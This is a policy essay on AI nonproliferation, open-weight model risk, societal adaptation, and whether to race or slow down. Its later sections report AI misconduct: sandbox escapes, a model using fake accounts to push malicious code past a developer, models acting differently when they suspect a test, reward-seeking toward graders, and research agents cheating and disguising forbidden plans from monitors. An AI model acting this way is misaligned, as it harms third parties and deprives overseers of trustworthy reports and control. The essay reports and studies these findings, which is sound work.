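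Someone who downloads a model may still be unable to run it, though. The best open-weight model in December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the three-trillion-parameter class. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model that size takes up about 1.5 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of a gaming card. A terrorist would have to rent a server or buy access from a company that runs the model. Identity checks by those companies could therefore help until smaller models can do the same things.

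### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Beginning in April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that companies responsible for widely used software, such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The restriction had measurable results. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a lead of a few weeks might have been all these defenders needed.

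OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's hacking tests the same month, but OpenAI also kept its model's weights private. The first open-weight model to come close was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, it scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. So this level of hacking ability was unavailable in open-weight models for about half a year. Anthropic's decision was only part of the reason, since nobody else had released the weights of an equally capable model in the meantime.

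Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and little had visibly gone wrong in the month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and he accepts that "fine" may be too mild a word for a period of expensive turbulence.

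Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Firefox's makers had been among the first to use Mythos Preview, but after half a year with that better model, the browser still had at least one exploitable flaw. Finding such a flaw is only one step in an attack, since the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

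### The June restrictions and de facto licensing

The American government's restrictions were more abrupt. In early June, an executive order from President Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the order allowed up to 30 days' early access and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

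Anthropic restored its models on July 1, after 19 days, and officials lifted the restrictions on OpenAI at about the same time. The withdrawal had no clear benefit. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the government acted because of a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in openly available models. If Anthropic was right, attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The ban applied worldwide, so it may also have interrupted defenders' work. Limiting GPT-5.6 made more sense, because officials can test a model before its release without taking it away from people who already depend on it.

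The episode had a more lasting effect on how companies release models. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government has not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had already objected that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

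Secrecy and unpredictability can also make the public less safe. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that no mechanism compels a company to tell the government about a dangerous biological capability it finds in its next model. Executives who have watched a competitor lose its main products overnight might keep quiet, and the government would lose the time it needed to prepare.

### Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro

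Moonshot tried to make a model less dangerous while still making it available to everyone. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent.

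Moonshot therefore gave up about a tenth of the score it could have had, and about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that advanced hacking skills emerge when developers train models to do software engineering. If so, removing much more of the hacking ability would presumably make the model worse at programming, a skill many of its customers want.

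The change affects every copy of the model and has no end date, unlike the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. But anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing material. The change may therefore make misuse somewhat harder for people who lack the skill to retrain a model, but it will probably do little to stop a competent criminal group.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the decision to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Moonshot's willingness to accept even a small loss is encouraging because it shows a leading Chinese developer sees some reason to limit what it publishes.

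### The case against extraordinary intervention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should be very reluctant to restrict what AI companies may release. The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" rules. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

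- It restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, not harm that has happened.
- It puts the burden on people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals might use.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders.

When the June order was still a rumour, they rated voluntary testing before release fairly low on this scale. The forced withdrawal that followed ranks much higher because it largely had all three features.

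They mainly argue that nonproliferation would take a great deal of money and effort and could still fail suddenly. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was feasible because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They say that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rivals can match frontier models within months. A government that tried to stop the spread anyway would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance how far they would go. They also warn that one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could make the whole system fail.

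The history of software supports the case against restricting dangerous capabilities. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because it feared that criminals would communicate in secret. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have also been free to download for years, and defenders now use them routinely.

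Neither example settles what to do about biology. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and programmers can release a fix for a software flaw within hours, but nobody can fix human bodies that way. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials, neither of which requires restricting AI. That is sensible, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stockpiles and monitoring for new diseases all take a long time to prepare. If defences take years, a delay of a few months helps less than it does for software, but the case for a longer delay is stronger.

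Kapoor and Narayanan also understate the role of chips. Their claim about bottlenecks is right for a fixed capability, which needs less hardware every year, but much weaker for the frontier, where a project still needs enormous data centres. They treat chip export controls as a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree.

Their argument about where such controls lead is stronger, and the events of June support it. But it can also be a reason to make some rules early. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that, without tested standards for open-weight models, officials in an emergency will only be able to ban a model or accept it. They want the government's civilian testing centre to develop those standards now so that a ban is not the default. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably agree with much of this. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they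 think drastic measures are appealing because the federal government struggles to make ordinary policy.

### Whether the United States and China could cooperate

Because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, American rules alone cannot keep a capability from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would have its own reasons to help contain it. The United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because no government wanted terrorists to have them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian weapons material.

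Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. In one of them, Kyle Chan proposes three kinds of cooperation. The two countries could agree to common limits on what help models will give with hacking, chemistry and biology, so that a criminal refused by an American model couldn't turn to a Chinese one. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. And they could set up a hotline, in case a terrorist group disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other.

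Easy alignment makes this kind of agreement more plausible than a joint frontier pause. Neither government has to give up its own best systems, and each has less reason to cheat. In the earlier game, a country that cheated on a pause might win the race, whereas a country that secretly let terrorists have a virus-making model would gain nothing and might be the first victim.

The respondents to Chan are mostly sympathetic but doubt his proposals are enough. Michael O'Hanlon notes that laboratories and computers are much harder to inspect than missile sites, and that countries have never agreed on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons. He thinks cooperation will work only if the major powers stop preparing to use the same technologies against each other. Zheng Lefeng thinks an agreement between two countries would send criminals to whichever third country had the weakest rules, so it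 has to expand to include more countries. Qi Haotian would start with small technical steps and warns against broad restrictions that keep useful AI from poorer countries.

The United States and China have agreed on little about AI so far. Zheng writes that they held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, without substantive results. Later that year, their presidents made a largely symbolic agreement that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

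A more awkward problem is that a ban on publishing dangerous weights would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so they could accept the ban fairly easily. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have won users by publishing their weights and would be giving up a commercial advantage. China might want something in return, such as easier access to chips, which Washington has been moving to restrict.

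### How much delay, and what it costs

Suppose both countries made developers wait six months before publishing the weights of any model above an agreed level of hacking skill. With the lag that AISI measured, this wait would keep each new level of skill from being freely available for ten to 13 months. If only the United States adopted the rule, it might gain no time. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model is already about three months behind the best Chinese one, so attackers would download the Chinese model.

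American law may not allow even that. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government limited room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include speech protections. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer and decided against it.

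Many people would lose something under such a ban. Users can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw a copy they already have. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Mozilla, which promotes open software, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants on phones with no signal. A ban would also leave everyone more dependent on a few companies and the governments that can pressure them.

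A rule that covered only models above a dangerous level of skill would not affect the Māori and cassava models at first. But Toner's argument implies that ever smaller models will cross any fixed level, so the rule would gradually cover more of what ordinary people use. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving each restriction an end date, perhaps a year after the first closed model reaches the level. Restrictions on help with pandemic viruses could last longer, because defences against them take longest to build. With a one-year limit, people who rely on open models would always be about a year behind the frontier, compared with roughly three to ten months now.

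## Whether society's speed of adaptation is a reason to go slower

Keeping a dangerous capability private for a year helps only if people can prepare for it within that year. Changing a law, retraining an accountant or testing a vaccine often takes longer. Some people therefore want AI to advance more slowly even if it always does what its operators intend.

People who want slower AI progress so that society can adapt worry more about the speed of change than its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takes over the jobs of 20 percent of workers, and that 2 percent of all workers can move into new jobs each year. If the change takes ten years, people find new work about as fast as they lose the old. If it takes two years, 16 percent of workers have no job at the end of the second year, and the last of them wait another eight years for one.

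*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by AI company employees, says that society may need the option of more time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Stephanie Chan, one of the signatories, added that AI may progress far faster than "societies and states can adapt".

Easy alignment could make this problem better or worse. Officials could use trustworthy AI to draft rules, and engineers could use it to repair software. But organisations would also hand more of their work to AI, and sooner. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is already becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can safeguard against the risks. If a power company's staff forget how to run the grid without AI, a data centre failure could cause a blackout however well aligned the AI is.

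### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. It compares adaptation to building flood defences, which is done alongside cutting carbon emissions.

They trace harm through five steps. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. A frontier pause acts on the first step and nonproliferation on the second. Adaptation acts on the last three. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign government. The company can respond in three ways:

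- Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt. The company could hide its employees' names and contact details.
- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company could train staff to spot fake emails and let only a few people open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage if the attack succeeds. The company could keep false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought.

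In another example, with no criminal involved, companies and governments might let AI make more and more of their important decisions because it is cheaper and usually better, until nobody can oversee those decisions. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in the most important roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, and requiring a person to approve some decisions. If alignment is easy, the AI would still follow its instructions, but the people giving them might no longer understand what they were asking for.

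The framework helps people think of defences but includes no estimates of how well they would work or how long they would take. To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Any of these steps can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the harm from smoking even after people widely understood it.

### The adaptation buffer

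Toner, who opposes lasting nonproliferation, proposes making better use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Power and water companies could use that time to prepare for AI-driven attacks. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and build factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. She offers these ideas only as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

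Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts forecast a capability six months before it appears, and that it becomes widely available six months after it appears. Defenders who start work at the forecast have 12 months to prepare. If their defences take 24 months to build, people go without these defences for the first 12 months that the capability is widely available.

The table shows what would change this. It counts months from the forecast and assumes that followers make progress independently and publish their models at once.

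| What changes | Capability appears | Widely available | Defences ready | Time without defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Experts forecast it six months earlier | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Followers wait six months before publishing | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Every developer works at half speed | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
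| Every developer halts for a year before it appears | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
| Only the leaders halt for a year before it appears | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Every leader halts for a year after it appears | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Defenders work twice as fast | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |

A halt by the leaders alone gains no time and costs defenders their head start, unless followers depend on copying the leaders.

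Governments may be most tempted to halt development after a capability has appeared, when everybody can see the danger. By then, a halt can delay only what the leading developers would have built next.

The first half of the buffer is useful only if people act on a forecast. Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, an interview about these ideas, describes the buffer as starting when someone first demonstrates a capability. By that definition, defenders in the example have only six months. In 2025, Toner thought people could already clearly forecast models able to help beginners make known pathogens. The later laboratory trial suggests that this warning came too early, which is better than too late.

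A developer that keeps a model private for six months delays its spread, but outsiders who don't know what it can do will also start preparing later. To give society more time to adapt, the developer has to share its test results while it withholds the model.

### How fast AI and institutions are moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published the best recent evidence that AI development is speeding up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about released and unreleased models and on interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

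This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

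In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling implies. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If computing power is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour required rises with the square of the speedup, to four to nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI now speeds up researchers' work about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at 12. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

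Others doubt that the trend will continue so smoothly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. These findings are a good reason to doubt the one-year extrapolation, but they are less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can easily tell whether a break-in has worked.

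If every developer doubled its speed, the 12-month buffer in the example would shrink to six months, and people would go without defences for 18 months. If only the leader sped up, the capability would appear in month 3, but followers would still reach it in month 12. Defenders would have at least as much time as before, and could use the new capability for longer before attackers got it. A study of one company can't show which case is closer to what would happen.

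The acceleration also shows how late a warning can come. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July 15, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The public learned this on November 5, almost four months later.

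Institutions vary even more in speed than AI developers do. With Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla could make a year's worth of repairs to Firefox in a month. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass American or European regulators, and that Congress can take several years to act.

The case for going slower is stronger for pandemics and mass unemployment than for most software flaws. Firefox's programmers could repair their own product, and AI could do much of the work. Preparing for a pandemic or mass unemployment involves clinical trials, construction, elections and millions of people changing their habits, and better AI speeds up only parts of that. Software flaws in critical infrastructure are a partial exception. Toner warns that the operators may find it extremely difficult to overhaul their security.

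### Many problems at once

A society that could handle each new problem separately might still fail if they all arrived at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a president's four-year term would cover 40 years of inventions. The two expect problems that include destructive new weapons, new ways to concentrate power, competition over resources in space, and the question of what people owe to AI systems that might have minds.

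Suppose a government team needs two years to prepare for each new problem. If four problems arrive 30 months apart, the team finishes each one before the next arrives. If they arrive three months apart, it doesn't finish the last one until eight years after the first arrived. The government could hire three more teams, and AI could help all of them, but a country has only one legislature, and voters can follow only so many debates at once.

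If alignment is easy, people could leave many of these problems to an aligned superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies several kinds of problem for which this wouldn't work. Some arise before superintelligence exists. Some can be solved only for a short time, or depend on early precedents. Others involve long delays between starting work and getting results. A superintelligence might design a vaccine factory in a minute, but if nobody had prepared the site or trained the staff, the vaccine would still come late.

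Problems that can wait for better AI give little reason to slow down, and some may be a reason to hurry. Extra time is most valuable for problems that AI causes early and that people can solve only by building or agreeing on something. Toner is pessimistic about a world that must handle several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil within a few years.

### Whether people already set the pace

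If people and organisations adopt AI slowly, society may already have much of the time that supporters of a slowdown want. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly, but think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how people and organisations change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed well in its developer's tests but much worse in hospitals. Experiences like this with one tool make hospitals careful about adopting new ones.

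Uptake elsewhere has been much faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In the part of 2026 for which Todd had figures, it was growing eightfold a year. Customers don't increase their spending that quickly on something they aren't using. But a company can buy AI for its programmers without changing how the rest of its business works, so these figures don't refute the claim that deep changes take longer.

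Slow adoption protects people from some dangers much better than others. A hospital has to buy a new system, test it, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers, while a criminal can download a model and use it the same evening. The organisations that need defences are often slow to adopt them. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, workers may have longer to adjust than many people fear, but defenders may fall further behind attackers.

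Slow adoption also makes a frontier pause a poor way to protect jobs. If companies are still years away from making full use of existing models, those models will keep replacing workers during the pause. Governments would do better to slow the layoffs directly.

Kapoor and colleagues think slowing down can buy valuable time to shape AI's effects. But they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want governments to improve slow institutions and to make resilience central to their defences against AI risks.

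### What people can prepare for in advance

Waiting also has limited value if people don't know what they are preparing for. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic favoured rules that only required developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures, because it feared stricter rules would miss the most important risks. Amodei writes that when a company sets itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the work.

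Like alignment researchers, planners would have no new models to learn from during a long pause. If progress slowed instead, they could watch each generation of AI in use and correct their plans before the next one arrived.

But some defences are useful against threats that nobody has described in detail. Masks protect against many airborne diseases, and backup generators keep a hospital running whether a hacker or a storm has cut the power. Governments can prepare these before they see a more capable model, so the Collingridge dilemma is a weak reason to do nothing.

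Slowing AI development also postpones its benefits, including medicines that could have saved people who die during the delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Amodei's mixed position

Amodei wants society to adapt faster and, since September 2026, wants AI to improve more slowly. In June he wrote that he worried more about regulators delaying AI's benefits in fields such as medicine than about them missing important risks there. He suggested that drug agencies decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and other steps in drug trials. The simulations could then come into use as soon as they worked.

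He proposed measures to slow job losses without slowing AI. Governments could give employers tax breaks for keeping staff, and wage insurance could pay workers the difference if they had to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on AI companies or capital gains could fund long-term income support. He accepted that these policies would make the economy less efficient, but expected faster growth from AI to make up for this.

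Faster drug approval could more than make up for slower AI progress. Suppose AI would discover a drug in January 2028 and approval would take seven and a half years, so patients would get it in mid-2035. If slower progress delayed the discovery by a year but reforms cut approval to five years, patients would get it in January 2034, 18 months sooner. With the reforms and no slowdown, they would get it in January 2033, so the slowdown needs a separate justification.

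In September, Amodei justified slowing down mainly by the need for more time to align and safeguard AI. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these problems, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. If alignment were easy, this reason would mostly disappear. He also wants the public to have more time to deliberate about how to use AI. That reason would remain, but he doesn't claim that it would justify a slowdown on its own.

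### Comparing a pause, a speed limit and staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and then to more, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this to give society more time to adapt. Trusted users get the benefits early, and everyone else can learn from their experience. But the extra time lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable model, which currently takes months.

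A speed limit caps how much AI capabilities may improve in a given period. If it covers every important developer, it gives society more time to adapt to each new capability, including those nobody has forecast. This helps when many problems arrive together, but the limit also delays useful capabilities.

Enforcing a limit on the rate of AI progress would be difficult. If a law allowed progress at up to 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR's figures could show Anthropic either well within the limit (at 1.1) or far above it (at 2.9). A rule that counted only released models would also miss the more capable ones that companies use internally. Amodei's plan would help with this by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has committed to providing this access and wants governments to require it of its competitors. Amodei then wants companies in democracies to agree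 on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

A pause is easier to define than a speed limit and better suited to a known danger with a known remedy. If a vaccine factory needed another 14 months, a 14-month pause on models that could help someone make the disease the vaccine prevents would have a clear purpose and an obvious end. A pause to give society time to adapt in general has no clear purpose or obvious end.

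Faster institutions would reduce the need for any of these. But governments can also act too fast, as American officials did in June when they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Amodei accepts that governments are often right to be slow because their powers are so serious. Legislatures could act faster and still keep control by agreeing in advance what officials may do when a model passes a particular test.

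If alignment is easy, governments should start with better forecasts, staged release and stronger defences, because these delay few of AI's benefits. A speed limit on AI development could be worth the delay if several slow preparations were under way and AI was likely to outpace them. Lawmakers could list those preparations in the law and have the limit end when they were complete, so that lifting it wouldn't require everyone to agree that society was ready.

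## Choosing before anyone knows how hard alignment is

A speed limit that ends when a list of preparations is complete would suit a world where alignment is easy. But governments have to choose a strategy before they know whether alignment is easy, so they can only act on how likely they think it is.

### When racing pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points if alignment is easy, because a hostile government is less likely to get superintelligence first. If alignment is hard, racing raises the chance by 30 points, because developers are more likely to lose control of what they build. Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. On average, racing changes the chance of disaster by

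30p − 5(1 − p) = 35p − 5

percentage points. Racing pays only if this is negative, so p has to be below one in seven, or about 14 percent. Someone who is 80 percent sure that alignment is easy should therefore not race, because the likely case contributes a gain of 4 points and the unlikely one a loss of 6.

More generally, if racing removes g points of risk when alignment is easy and adds h points when it is hard, racing lowers the expected risk if p, the probability that alignment is hard, is below g / (g + h). The table shows this limit for several values of g and h.

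| Risk removed if alignment is easy | 10 points added if hard | 30 points added if hard | 60 points added if hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 points | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| 15 points | 60% | 33% | 20% |

Only the ratio between the two numbers matters. If racing removed 10 points and added 60, the limit would still be one in seven.

The gain could easily be smaller than 5 points, since a bid for dominance might start a war or put a small group in permanent control. If those dangers outweigh the benefit of beating a hostile government, racing is not worthwhile even when alignment is certain to be easy. The loss could also be smaller than 30 points. If China were going to build the same uncontrollable AI a few months later anyway, the loss from an American race might be only 5 points, and the limit would rise to 50 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether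 Bessent is right that China won't pause.

The calculation treats all disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as permanent authoritarian rule should count the 30 points as 60, which lowers the limit to 8 percent.

### How much a test can change the decision

If there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is hard, racing adds 2 points of risk on average. A government that could first run a perfect test would race only if alignment was easy, and the average risk would fall by 4 points. Waiting for such a test would be worthwhile as long as the delay added less than 4 points of risk.

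Real tests are less reliable. Suppose an AI system always passes if alignment is easy, and passes half the time if alignment is hard. A pass then lowers the chance of hard alignment from 20 to 11 percent, which is low enough to justify racing. But if the system would pass 90 percent of the time even when alignment is hard, a pass lowers the chance only to 18 percent, and the government should not race. A pass can change the decision only if the system would fail at least a third of the time when alignment is hard.

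Good test results are therefore weak evidence if they would probably look the same either way.

### Fewer violations, more suspicion

Anthropic's newest models break the rules less often in tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3 percent.

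Mythos 5 had also caused trouble outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic had already found that when Mythos 5 acted recklessly to achieve a user's goals, its internal activity indicated that it knew it was breaking the rules.

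Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training might explain the improvement, or the models might have detected that they were being tested.

Mythos 5.2 suspects a test unusually often. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in an audit discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's own tests, a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

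This would not matter if the model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, as Anthropic wants. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Without one, nobody can tell how far the 3.1 percent figure applies to ordinary use.

The fall from 39 percent does suggest that developers can quickly correct a bad habit once they have seen it, but superalignment also requires them to correct habits they can't recognise. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) accepts that tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. The risk could be low even if aligning superintelligence is very hard, because a misaligned model may not yet be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

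### Pleasing the grader, and reading the model's mind

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research published a more worrying result in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scored the model's work. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted.

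If this happens generally, the training that makes models more capable can also make them less likely to do what their operators intend. A superintelligence that mainly pursued high scores might do excellent work until it found a way to control the scoring. But o3 is an old model, and the run included no safety training, which might have prevented the problem. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can have this effect, but not how strong the effect would be in a superintelligence or whether developers could counteract it.

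Researchers could settle much of this if they could read a model's goals directly. On December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, moved away from trying to explain them completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult and that the team will focus on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Work on translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

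This is bad news about checking alignment, but it isn't direct evidence that alignment is hard. Training might produce a trustworthy superintelligence that nobody could show to be trustworthy. A cautious government would then wait longer than it needed to.

This evidence would look much the same if alignment were easy for today's models but hard for superintelligence. It therefore probably doesn't justify putting the chance of hard alignment below one in seven, particularly when Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan for superintelligence yet.

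### Can AI do the alignment research?

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on automated researchers aligning the next generation of AI in time. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a small part of this idea during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common alignment failures to fix, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, lying under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests.

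Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour and built on whatever scored best. The rules excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours to propose methods. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers could not test and refine their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

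Monitors caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods involved cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

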